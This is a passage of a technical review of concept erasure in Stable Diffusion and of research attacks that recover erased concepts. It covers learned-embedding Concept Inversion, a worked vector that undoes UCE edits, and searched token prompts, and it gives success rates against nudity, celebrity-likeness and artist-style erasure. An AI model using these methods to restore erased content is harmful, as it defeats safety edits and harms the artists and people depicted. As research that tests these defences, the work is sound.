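# Recovering Erased Concepts from Concept-Erased Diffusion Models

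## How concepts are erased from Stable Diffusion and what was claimed

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a class of object, a cartoon character or nudity. Most early work on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that anyone can download and run. Its developers trained it on more than two billion English image–caption pairs from the web. Users soon found that naming a working illustrator in a prompt produced pictures in that illustrator's style, and several artists sued.

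Two remedies for unsafe images came before concept erasure. Stable Diffusion shipped with a filter that blanked out images it classed as unsafe, but the code was public and users switched the filter off. For version 2.0, the developers retrained the model on a filtered image collection. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 GPU-hours. They ran both versions on the same test prompts and counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

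Erasure edits the weights of a finished model (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), which takes minutes or hours. Researchers published half a dozen such methods in 2023. The edited weights are the erased model, and the weights before editing, most often those of Stable Diffusion 1.4, are the original model. Recovery means getting the erased model to produce the erased concept again. Other researchers managed this within months, as in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023).

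### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Its autoencoder compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into an image. The rest of the process happens on latents, which reduces the computation needed.

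The central part of Stable Diffusion is a network called the U-Net. The developers mix random noise of a random strength into the latent of a real image and train the U-Net to estimate the added noise. This estimate is called the noise prediction. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, computes a noise prediction with the U-Net, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats this for a few dozen steps. The autoencoder then decodes the result.

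The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns each word or word fragment into a vector called an embedding. The U-Net reads these vectors in its cross-attention layers. In each such layer, every location in the half-finished image produces a query vector Q. Two matrices turn each word's embedding c into a key, K = W_K·c, and a value, V = W_V·c. The layer then computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

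where d is the length of the key vectors. In words: the layer compares the query with every key, converts the matches into shares that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. If the prompt is "a church beside a lake", the part of the image where the church is forming matches the key for "church" best and receives mostly the value for "church". The text reaches the picture only through W_K and W_V in these layers. The remaining layers of the U-Net work on the image alone, though they too hold plenty of information about what churches look like.

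One more step matters a great deal for erasure. On its own, a noise prediction that takes the prompt into account follows the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network on images with class labels (such as a breed of dog) and, by dropping the label at random, also without them. At generation time they ran it both ways and exaggerated the difference. Stable Diffusion does the same with text in place of the label. Written in the form common for Stable Diffusion, with x the noisy latent and c the prompt, the guided prediction is

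guided = ε(x) + α · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here ε(x) is the unconditional prediction, made with an empty prompt; ε(x, c) is the conditional prediction; and α is the guidance strength, typically 7.5. Ho and Salimans write the same formula as (1 + w)·ε(x, c) − w·ε(x), so α = 1 + w.

This example follows one of the 16,384 numbers in the noise prediction for a 512×512 image. Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0.2 and the conditional prediction for "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" is 0.5. The prompt shifts the prediction by 0.3, and guidance multiplies that shift by 7.5, giving 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45.

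### Erased Stable Diffusion

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the model's weights to reproduce the effect of reversed guidance, which steers images away from a concept. It needs only a short text naming the concept as input.

They begin with the distribution of images they would like to have. Write P*(x) for the probability that the original model gives to image x, and P*(c|x) for the probability that x would earn the label c. The desired distribution is proportional to

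P*(x) / P*(c|x)^η

so an image becomes rarer the more it looks like the concept, and η (eta) sets how harshly. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of the logarithm of this expression into ∇log P*(x) − η[∇log P*(x|c) − ∇log P*(x)]. A diffusion model's noise prediction estimates exactly this kind of gradient, up to a negative factor, so each gradient can give way to a prediction. The training target is then

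target = ε*(x) − η · [ε*(x, c) − ε*(x)]

with the star marking the original model.

Training uses two copies of the U-Net, one frozen and one trainable. The trainable copy produces a partly denoised latent from the concept's name. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for that latent, one with the name and one without, and the formula combines them into the target. Training then adjusts the trainable copy so that its own prediction, given the name, moves towards the target. This needs no outside images because the original model supplies all the information about what to erase. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), which works on a newer kind of image model, still includes ESD among its baselines.

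In the one-number example with η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. If training reaches this target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.2, the guided prediction for the Van Gogh prompt is 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the original model. Guidance multiplies the reversed shift by 7.5, just as it did the original shift. With η = 3, the target would be −0.7 and the guided prediction −6.55.

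Some later summaries oversimplify ESD. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes it as mapping the concept to an empty prompt. This is exactly true only when η = 0, where the target is 0.2 and the prompt has no effect. With any positive η, the erased model steers away from the concept, so its output for the concept's name still depends on what the original model learned about the concept.

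The formula with P*(x) describes the distribution of all images, whatever the prompt, but the training step corrects the prediction for only one prompt, the concept's name. How far the correction spreads to other prompts depends on the network and on which weights the training may change.

Gandikota and colleagues therefore offer two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. Since these layers respond to the words of the prompt, the erasure stays close to the name: after the authors removed "Van Gogh" this way, other painters' styles barely moved. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt mentions it. The authors illustrate this with pictures of a car, where the self-attention layers help to draw the car's features even when the word "car" is missing. Removing Van Gogh with ESD-u also stripped parts of his manner from images in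 many other styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists' styles and ESD-u for objects and nudity. (The assumption that the unconditional prediction stays at 0.2 is weakest for ESD-u, because the layers it changes also serve the empty prompt.)

### Overwriting a concept with an anchor

ESD specifies what the model should avoid, while the method in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) specifies what it should draw instead. The user picks an anchor concept, a broader or similar category, such as "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat, "robot" for R2D2, or "painting" for Van Gogh. Training then makes the model respond to the erased concept's name as it responds to the anchor's.

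The procedure starts with 200 prompts that contain the anchor, such as a photo of a cat. The original model generates 1,000 images from them. Each prompt also gets a twin in which the target replaces the anchor, so "cat" becomes "Grumpy Cat". Kumari and colleagues then compared two training objectives:

- In the model-based version, noise goes onto a cat image and the model predicts that noise under both prompts. The training reduces the distance between the prediction for "Grumpy Cat" and the prediction for "cat", and it holds the "cat" side fixed.
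- In the noise-based version, the authors pair the "Grumpy Cat" prompt with ordinary cat images and run normal diffusion training on the mismatched pairs.

Both aim to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the images for the two prompts. The model-based version converged faster and did less harm to neighbouring concepts, so the rest of the paper uses it. An extra loss term on the anchor preserves "cat", which erasing "Grumpy Cat" could otherwise damage because the phrase contains that word.

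In the single-number example, if the anchor prompt "a painting" gives 0.3, concept ablation moves the Van Gogh prediction from 0.5 to 0.3. Guidance then yields 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, the value for an ordinary painting, so nothing pushes the image away from Van Gogh in particular.

They also tried a cruder method, training the model to maximise its loss on the target concept. As training went on, the images turned into noise, and images of related concepts also got worse.

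They also compared changing the cross-attention matrices, the whole U-Net, and only the word embeddings. Editing only the embeddings worked well when the character's name was spelled correctly, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the character back, so users could circumvent the erasure by accident. The cross-attention edit still worked despite such mistakes.

### Solving for the new weights

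ESD and concept ablation change the weights through gradual training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), described in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), instead calculates the new weights in one step. Because W_K and W_V are plain matrices, making the word "Kelly" produce the key and value of another word is a linear least-squares problem, which has an exact solution.

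The user supplies a list E of concepts to edit and a list P of concepts to preserve. Each concept c in E gets a replacement c*, for instance "art" for an artist's name. Write W₀ for the old matrix and W for the new one. The method picks the W that minimises

Σ over E of ‖W·c − W₀·c*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W·p − W₀·p‖²

The first sum pulls the erased name towards the output that the replacement used to have. The second keeps every listed neighbour p where it was. Setting the derivative to zero gives

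W = (Σ_E W₀c*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ppᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ)⁻¹

and the program applies this to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. The edit takes less than a minute. No images enter the calculation, and no training.

In a toy version of this edit, embeddings have two numbers and the matrix is a single row, W₀ = (4, 1). The word to erase has the embedding (1, 0), so its old value is 4. The replacement has the embedding (0, 1) and the value 1, and it also goes on the preserve list. The solution is W = (1, 1), which gives both words the value 1. But an unlisted neighbouring word with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) drops from 3.8 to 1.4. Words close to the erased one shift with it unless the editor adds them to the preserve list, because the equation constrains only the listed vectors.

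UCE uses the empty prompt as the replacement for nudity and similar concepts. Like ESD-x, it leaves the rest of the U-Net unchanged.

### Other methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) sorts erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form solutions (which calculate the new weights directly, as UCE does) and inference-time interventions, which act during image generation. Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia fine-tune the model, and MACE combines fine-tuning with a closed-form step.

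*Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains the U-Net to reduce attention from every part of the image to the concept's words, so that those words have less influence on the picture. It needs a few reference images but no replacement concept, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that it can take as little as 30 seconds. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) adapts methods from continual learning, the study of how networks can learn new tasks without losing old ones, to make the model forget chosen data and keep the rest. It uses images generated by the original model in place of the data to be remembered.

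*MACE* (2024) trains a small add-on to the weights (a LoRA adapter) for each concept to be erased, then fuses all the adapters into the cross-attention matrices with a closed-form step like UCE's. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), it can erase up to 100 concepts together but requires a separate training run for each.

Inference-time methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene while the image is being generated. A negative prompt replaces the empty-prompt prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the unwanted concept, so that each step moves away from that concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, from Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), keeps the normal formula and adds a third prediction for a text describing the unwanted material. It subtracts a correction wherever the user's prompt would lead towards that text, usually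 after a few warm-up steps to preserve the picture's composition. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) reports that negative prompts and a related guidance method strongly reduced unwanted output across several models, although some prompts still often produced it.

### The standard tests

The 2023 papers settled on a small stock of tests, which most later attacks and defences reuse.

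Nudity erasure is usually tested on I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users. Schramowski and colleagues collected them in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts never mention the unwanted content, so they test whether the model produces it without being asked. Researchers generate one image per prompt and run NudeNet, which detects specific body parts. In the ESD paper, NudeNet flagged 796 images from the original model, about 17% of the total, and 134 from ESD-u, a drop of 83%. The UCE team measured ESD-u on the same prompts and reported a 64% reduction, and 49% for their own method. The two teams shared members but got quite different figures for ESD-u, so such numbers can depend heavily on details of the evaluation.

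The test for object erasure uses Imagenette, ten easily recognised classes from the ImageNet photo collection: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. The experimenters erase one class, generate 500 images of each of the ten, and classify the images with ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier. The averages over the ten classes are as follows.

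| Model | Classifier finds the erased class | Classifier finds the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| ESD-u | 12.6% | 63.2% |
| UCE | 2.6% | 79.8% |

The averages include some poor cases. After ESD-u erased "church", the classifier still found a church in 54.2% of the images, down from 73.8%. Gandikota and colleagues observed that ESD-u had removed the crosses but left the buildings. Parachutes lost their ribs, but the classifier still recognized them in 23.8% of images. Erasing "French horn" cut accuracy on that class from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%. The classifier recognized cassette players in only 15.6% of the original model's images of them, so there was little to erase.

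The ESD paper measures the same tradeoff by varying η. At η = 1, ESD removed 83% of nudity cases and reduced accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%. At η = 3 the figures were 88% and 14%, and at η = 10 they were 92% and 34%, so most of the accuracy loss came with the last few points of erasure.

Styles are harder to score because no detector can settle what looks like Van Gogh, so the ESD study used human raters. Thirteen participants saw five genuine works by an artist and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a further image was by the same artist. Genuine works averaged 3.85, and the original model's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by similar artists (3.16). Images from ESD-x averaged 1.12, well below those from Safe Latent Diffusion (2.00) and a negative prompt (2.22), though thirteen raters is a small sample.

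Kumari and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, as a two-way classifier, checking whether each image was closer to the target's name or the anchor's. Later work on attacks more often uses a style classifier, a network trained on labelled paintings that returns the most likely artist from a long list. Either kind of classifier can be used to compute an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test prompts for which the classifier detects the erased concept in the output.

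Only concept ablation was tested on memorised images, which are training pictures that the model reproduces almost exactly when given a certain caption. Across eight such captions, the share of outputs that a copy detector matched to the original picture fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

Researchers also measure how much erasure damages images of other concepts, usually with captions from the COCO photo collection. FID compares the generated images with real photographs (lower is better), and a CLIP score measures how well they match their captions. By these measures, UCE could remove 100 artists with little loss. At 500, the images were badly degraded, with FID rising from about 15 to 72.

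### What the authors claimed

In their abstract, Gandikota and colleagues claim that ESD, unlike filters and guidance methods, removes concepts permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction, they claim only that users with the parameters cannot *easily* circumvent it. In the conclusion, they return to the stronger claim and describe the parameters as safe to distribute.

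Part of this claim is clearly right. A safety filter is a few lines of code that anybody can delete, and so is a negative prompt or the extra term in Safe Latent Diffusion. An erased model has no such component to remove. But the experiments do not test whether the concept can be recovered. They all give the model ordinary prompts and examine the images, and none involves anyone trying to get the concept back. The closest is a check on synonyms, in which the authors erased the Eiffel Tower using five paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and then asked for it by name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images and the erased models in 38 on average. The authors take this as evidence that the method responds to meaning rather than to particular words. It is, but the erased models still drew the tower about half as often as the original.

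Kumari and colleagues claimed much less. They found that after they removed Van Gogh's style, their model still generated a starry night when prompted with the painting's title, and that ablating the title as well fixed this. They state that a user with full access to the weights can restore the concept by fine-tuning. They add that someone without the weights might use repeated optimisation to find a prompt that brings it back, though they expect this to be much harder.

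Zhang and colleagues also recognized that a user can recover a concept by learning a new embedding for it. They therefore reject deleting the concept's word from the model's vocabulary, which in their view forgets nothing. Their own method, Forget-Me-Not, includes an optional first step that learns an embedding to locate the concept before removing it. They did not repeat this step on the finished model to test whether the concept could be recovered.

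These claims are hard to compare without stating assumptions about what an attacker has and may change. Four sets of such assumptions, called threat models, cover the work on recovering concepts from erased models.

| Threat model | What the attacker has | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | A text box, as on a hosted service | Writing prompts, looking at the images, trying again |
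| Weights readable | A copy of the erased model, which stays unchanged | Computing gradients through the model; feeding it embeddings that match no word |
| Weights editable | The same copy, with freedom to train it | Fine-tuning on any images |
| Original model also at hand | The erased and original models side by side | Using the original's predictions as a guide in any of the other attacks |

Inference-time methods offer protection only when the operator runs the code and users just submit prompts. Even then, an attacker need not be sophisticated. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) is about prompts that lead to a concept without naming it. The claim in ESD's abstract, which mentions "access to model weights", covers at least users who can read the weights and, on a natural reading, those who can edit them. Kumari and colleagues concede that their method does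 not protect against users who can edit the weights, and they leave the other cases open.

Anyone who can read the weights on their own computer can also edit them, so the distinction between reading and editing is a rule of the experiment. If the weights stay fixed, the erased model could already produce any image it generates, whereas fine-tuning uses new images that may have retaught the model what was erased.

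The assumption in the last row is the easiest to meet in practice, though it looks the most demanding, because the methods here were all demonstrated on Stable Diffusion, whose original weights are public. Someone who just wants Van Gogh pictures can use those weights. Erasure keeps a concept from a determined user only if that user never had the original model, as when a company trains a model privately and releases only the erased version.

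## Recovery with learned word embeddings

Kumari and colleagues left open what a user can do by reading an erased model's weights without changing them. Minh Pham and four colleagues tested that case in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024). They attacked every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by 19 September 2023: ESD, UCE, concept ablation, Forget-Me-Not, Selective Amnesia, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. They used the erased models that the methods' developers had released and made the rest with the public code.

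The attacker has a copy of the erased model, knows which erasure method produced it, and can find a few pictures of the concept with an image search. The attacker also has a good graphics card but is not allowed to change the model's weights, because fine-tuning on enough pictures would bring back any concept.

### Textual Inversion

The attack, Concept Inversion, adapts a technique called Textual Inversion. Rinon Gal and colleagues developed Textual Inversion so that people could teach an image generator a new word for something of their own, say a particular teapot, from a few photographs. Stable Diffusion's text encoder begins by looking up a vector for each word or word fragment in a table, and only then processes the vectors together. Textual Inversion adds one row to the table, under a made-up word, and learns the vector v that belongs there:

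v* = the v that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, v, t)‖²

Here z_t is the latent of an example picture with noise ε mixed in at strength t, and ε_θ is the model's noise prediction when the prompt contains the made-up word. Each step adds random noise to a picture, uses the model to estimate that noise, and measures the error. It then computes how the error would change with each number in v and adjusts v slightly to reduce it. The model's developers used the same loss to train the network's hundreds of millions of weights, whereas Textual Inversion adjusts only the 768 numbers in v and leaves the network unchanged.

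Concept Inversion runs this procedure on the erased model with pictures of the erased concept. In the one-number example of the previous section, ESD moved the prediction for Van Gogh's name from 0.5 to −0.1. Suppose the noise added to a Van Gogh painting is 0.5 at that position. With the name in the prompt, the erased model's squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. The procedure shifts v until the erased model predicts something close to 0.5, and guidance then gives about 2.45, as in the original model. The user types the made-up word in place of the artist's name.

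Six images were enough to recover an erased style, and the team used 30 for an erased object. Researchers call a learned embedding used as input a soft prompt, and attackers also use soft prompts against language models.

### Why negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion needed another objective

The plain objective worked on the five methods that edit weights and failed on the two that act during image generation. The guidance formula shows why. A negative prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so Textual Inversion learns an embedding that acts as another name for Van Gogh, with a prediction of about 0.5. But the prediction for his real name now replaces the empty-prompt prediction in the formula, so the guided prediction is 0.5 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5, compared with the 2.45 that would produce a Van Gogh. The learned embedding meets the training objective, but guidance no longer amplifies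 the style.

Pham and colleagues therefore put the whole guidance formula into the objective. They look for the v that makes these two quantities equal, where c is the concept's name:

ε(x) + α·[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]  and  ε(x, c) + α·[ε(x, v) − ε(x, c)]

The left side is ordinary guidance towards the concept, and the right side is what the model computes with the negative prompt in place. In the example, 0.5 + 7.5 × (ε(x, v) − 0.5) has to equal 2.45, so the prediction for v must be 0.76. The learned word therefore has to stand for an exaggerated Van Gogh, with a prediction further from the empty prompt's than the prediction for his name is. The example pictures are used only for the noisy latents, because the target comes from the model's own predictions.

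Safe Latent Diffusion's correction at each step contains a running average of the corrections at earlier steps, so an exact calculation would require keeping the whole chain in memory. The team approximated the chain with a sample of evenly spaced steps and noticed that using more memory gave a better approximation and a stronger attack.

For these two methods the attack matters mainly to an operator who runs the code and lets users supply their own embeddings.

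### Objects and likenesses

For objects, the team used the Imagenette test, with the made-up word in place of the object's name. For likenesses, they erased two film actors and used a celebrity detector. The table gives the share of images in which the classifier found the erased concept. For the original model, this share was 77.9% for objects and 90.9% for likenesses.

| Method | Objects, by name | Objects, learned embedding | Share of the original's 77.9% | Likenesses, by name | Likenesses, learned embedding |
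|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% | 77% | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% | 76% | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Concept ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% | 58% | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% | 57% | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% | 52% | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% | 98% | 44.7% | 73.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% | 102% | 5.0% | 72.3% |
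| Mean of the seven | 9.89% | 57.94% | 74% | 8.15% | 65.6% |

Some of the study's averages cover only four of the seven methods (ESD, UCE, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion). For likenesses, the reported average after the attack is 67.13% for these four, while the study's figures for all seven average 65.6%. For objects, the main text of the conference version reports a rise from 13.68% to 68.8% for the same four methods.

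The "by name" columns show that the methods work when a prompt simply names the concept. ESD did better here than in its original test. Gandikota and colleagues still found a church in 54.2% of images after erasing "church", while Pham's team, using the suggested settings, found one in 0.8%. With a learned embedding, the same erased model produced a church in 87.4% of images, so the more thorough erasure gave no protection against this attack.

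The averages conceal large differences between objects, as the scores with learned embeddings show for three of the methods that edit weights.

| Object | Original model, by name | ESD | Share of original (ESD) | UCE | Concept ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 87.4% | 110% | 82.2% | 72.6% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 94.2% | 98% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Cassette player | 6.4% | 6.2% | 97% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
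| Gas pump | 76.6% | 73.8% | 96% | 73.0% | 31.2% |
| Chain saw | 68.6% | 64.0% | 93% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| French horn | 99.3% | 81.6% | 82% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 59.7% | 75% | 20.6% | 29.4% |
| Garbage truck | 83.2% | 57.0% | 69% | 89.6% | 79.4% |
| English springer | 93.6% | 48.2% | 51% | 69.6% | 32.6% |
| Golf ball | 96.2% | 28.6% | 30% | 18.6% | 28.4% |

The learned embeddings recovered parachutes almost completely from all three, but mostly failed to recover golf balls. The share recovered can exceed 100%, as it does for churches, because the classifier scores how recognisable the pictures are, and an embedding fitted to 30 clear photographs of churches can produce clearer churches than the word "church" does.

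The part that the attack did not recover, 23% on average for ESD, may be knowledge that the erasure destroyed, but the shortfall could equally arise because a single vector has too little influence on the model or because the optimisation stopped at a poor solution. One comparison supports the first explanation. On golf balls, the attack reached 88.4% with a negative prompt and 98.8% with Safe Latent Diffusion, both of which leave the original weights intact, so golf balls are not inherently hard to recover. However, the attack on those two methods targets the model's own prediction for "golf ball", which is easier to match than a set of photographs from the web. Deciding between the explanations would require running plain Textual Inversion on the original model for the same ten objects, which the study's object results do not include.

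The attack also failed in a few cases. After Forget-Me-Not, the learned embeddings produced no churches or English springers, and produced chain saws in only 0.2% of images. Pham and colleagues found that the models on which the attack struggled also drew unrelated things badly, and concluded that such models are of little practical use. That is a fair point about those models, but the team had to choose Forget-Me-Not's training length themselves because the details were unpublished, so the damage may come from their settings rather than the method. Either way, the study's claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is stronger than the results in its table support.

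### Styles and nudity

For styles, the team repeated ESD's human study, which used a 1-to-5 scale, but with 50 participants instead of 13. Each participant gave 96 ratings. The study lists six styles, one of them twice. They include Van Gogh, Thomas Kinkade and the film series *Ajin: Demi Human*.

Raters gave images from the erased models an average score of 1.31 when the prompt named the artist and 3.7 (3.85 in the conference version) when it used a learned embedding. The results were similar across methods. Selective Amnesia went from 1.12 to 3.55, Forget-Me-Not from 1.43 to 3.66 and concept ablation from 1.47 to 3.84. The recovered images even scored higher than the original model's imitations. This may be because the embedding was learned from a few chosen works of the kind the raters were comparing against, while the artist's name covers everything the model saw under that name, rather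 than because the erased models imitate Van Gogh better.

The learned embeddings also recovered styles in usable form. The team placed the recovered concepts in new scenes and used CLIP to score how well the images matched both the example pictures and the new prompt. The erased models scored about as well as the original model.

For nudity, Pham's team put the learned word in front of each I2P prompt and ran NudeNet on the results. The average number of detections per type of body part was 99.75 for the original model, 26.21 for the seven erased models, and 170.93 for the erased models with the learned word. With eight types, the original model's total was 798 detections, which came from only 382 images, so the 796 reported in the ESD paper is probably also a count of detections. The erased models with the learned word exceeded the original because most I2P prompts do not ask for nudity,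 and the learned word added that request to every prompt. Recovery varied more than it did for styles. The average rose from 12.5 to 252.63 for concept ablation, but only from 2.5 to 5 for Selective Amnesia. The team considers the attack on Selective Amnesia a failure and notes that this model had also become worse at unrelated concepts.

Safe Latent Diffusion was the hardest of the seven erasure methods to get around in these tests. It comes in four strengths, and the attack usually overcame the three weaker ones. The strongest resisted it best, but can change an image so much that it no longer fits the prompt.

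### Erasure as input filtering

Pham and colleagues hypothesize that these results occur because the methods filter inputs. Erasure changes how the model responds to the concept's name and similar text, and the developers of each method then evaluate it on the same kind of text. The appendix of the conference version explains this in terms of probability. The goal is a low P(x), the overall probability of an image x that shows the concept, but the methods reduce P(x|y), the probability given a prompt y, and only for certain prompts. ESD's formula and its training step differ in the same way. Nobody can compute P(x) directly for a model of this size, so Pham and colleagues suggest training against adversarial inputs instead, though they warn that this may reduce image quality.

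For UCE the hypothesis is literally true, as its own formula shows. Every term in the expression for the new matrix W begins with the old matrix W₀, so one can take W₀ out and write W = W₀·M, with

M = (Σ_E c*cᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ) · (Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ppᵀ)⁻¹

M depends only on text embeddings, not on the model's weights, so it is the same for the keys and values in every cross-attention layer. UCE is therefore equivalent to multiplying the text vector c by M before passing it to the original U-Net. If M has an inverse, giving the erased model M⁻¹·c produces the same output as giving the original model c.

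The toy edit from the previous section illustrates this once the neighbouring word (0.8, 0.6) joins the preserve list. The new matrix is W = (1.96, 1.72), and the value of the erased word (1, 0) falls from 4 to 1.96. The vector (9.5, −8.5) restores it, since 1.96 × 9.5 − 1.72 × 8.5 = 4, and would do the same for any other matrix edited with the same lists. No word lies near (9.5, −8.5), so a test made of prompts would never find it. The guarantee fails with the shorter preserve list of the earlier toy, where M has no inverse and the erased direction is gone. It may also fail for Concept Inversion, which sets a vector at the input of the text encoder, whereas M acts on the output, and the encoder may be unable to produce the required vector. For methods that change the rest of the U-Net, such as ESD-u, no such formula exists.

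### The transfer test

As further evidence for input filtering, Pham and colleagues (2023) gave embeddings learned on erased models to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which also generated the concept. They take this to mean that erasure is "merely remapping the concept in token space", so that Van Gogh's style, for example, has moved from his name to some other vector.

The result doesn't fit well with the idea that erasure moved Van Gogh's style to a new vector. If it had, the vector would not have produced his style in the original model, but it did. Erasure weakened the response to his name and left the response to this vector alone. The conference version explains the result better. According to that version, the methods suppress the concept for inputs that correspond to its text, other embeddings trigger it in both the original and erased models, and "some degree of input filtering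 is occurring".

Even this weaker conclusion needs care, because an input can get past a filter in two ways. It can be distorted so that the filter turns it back into the concept, as (9.5, −8.5) is, or it can represent the concept in a form that the filter barely changes. A vector of the first kind should not transfer, since the original matrix (4, 1) gives it the value 29.5, far from 4. Transfer therefore suggests that Concept Inversion found vectors of the second kind, which makes the erasure look narrow.

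An embedding might instead describe Van Gogh's style through general features such as thick strokes, swirls, and blue against yellow, which both models can produce whether or not the erased one retains anything specific to him. Such an embedding would also transfer, so the transfer test alone cannot settle the question. A separate control provides evidence against this explanation, since inversion did much worse on concepts largely missing from the training data. The transfer test is also limited evidence, consisting of pictures for one style and four methods, with no scores. One of the four, Safe Latent Diffusion, uses the original model's weights, so in that case the test shows only that the embedding still works with the safety term switched off.

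### How common such embeddings are

Pham's team found one working vector for each concept and model, learning each one from pictures of the concept. The defence they suggest, training against a few known vectors, helps only if few such vectors exist.

In *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025) learned embeddings for a whole prompt instead of one word and started the search from many random points. On a model erased with ESD, they found an embedding near each starting point that recovered the concept. If that holds for other methods, a defender who blocks the embeddings found so far will leave many others that still recover it.

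The paper argues that recovery is certain when a concept is erased by changing only the text encoder, as some methods do. The U-Net is unchanged, so the embedding the original encoder produced for "Van Gogh" will still make it generate images in Van Gogh's style. An attacker only needs to find that embedding, or one that has the same effect.

Beerens and colleagues found that Scissorhands was the most resistant on objects of the erasure methods they attacked. It resets the weights most closely tied to the concept and then retrains the model. The result agrees with Pham's object results, where recovery was nearly complete for methods that leave the weights unchanged and lower for methods that edit them. But an embedding for a whole prompt has many more adjustable numbers than one for a single word, so it can supply more of the image. Recovering a concept with a whole-prompt embedding is therefore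 weaker evidence that the model had kept the concept.

Later work has kept learned embeddings as a standard test. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that goes beyond text prompts, found that erasure holds reliably against basic prompts but that concepts frequently return with learned embeddings. *TINA* (2026) criticizes attacks that search for new text inputs to produce the concept, and it counts Concept Inversion among them. It assumes that a model can keep its visual knowledge of a concept however its link to text changes. If so, a failed inversion, like Forget-Me-Not's churches, shows only that the learned vector did not produce the concept, and the model may still be able to draw it.

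A learned vector also has a practical weakness as an attack because nobody can type it into a text box. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario has limited practicality. Beerens and colleagues' algorithm, RECORD, instead searches for a sequence of tokens from the model's ordinary vocabulary.

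## Recovery with searched text prompts

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the text encoder's vocabulary, and anyone can type them into a text box. The CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 49,408 of them. A token search can only choose among the vectors already in the encoder's table, whereas Concept Inversion can choose any vector.

A success is easier to interpret when the search adds only three tokens to the prompt. Three tokens hold about 47 bits, as much as six characters of plain text, which is too little to describe Van Gogh's brushwork. If adding them brings the style back, nearly all of it must have come from the erased model. A learned vector of 768 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 12,288 bits, so it might carry part of the style it seems to recover. Longer text prompts also weaken the argument, because the encoder accepts up to 77 tokens, which leaves room for a fairly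 detailed description.

A working prompt is also stronger evidence that ordinary users could recover the concept, because it works on hosted services that accept only text and users can copy it from a forum. They may type one by accident, as with the misspelled names that brought characters back in Kumari and colleagues' tests. But many searched prompts are strings of unrelated fragments that nobody would type by chance.

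Three attacks differ in what the attacker needs. *Prompting4Debugging* (P4D; Chin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses the original model to guide the search for prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, from *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), uses a single picture in place of the original model. (Forget-Me-Not is by a different team.) *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) searches without the erased model.

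| Attack | Erased model's weights | Original model | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4D | Needed | Needed | A prompt that makes the original model draw the concept |
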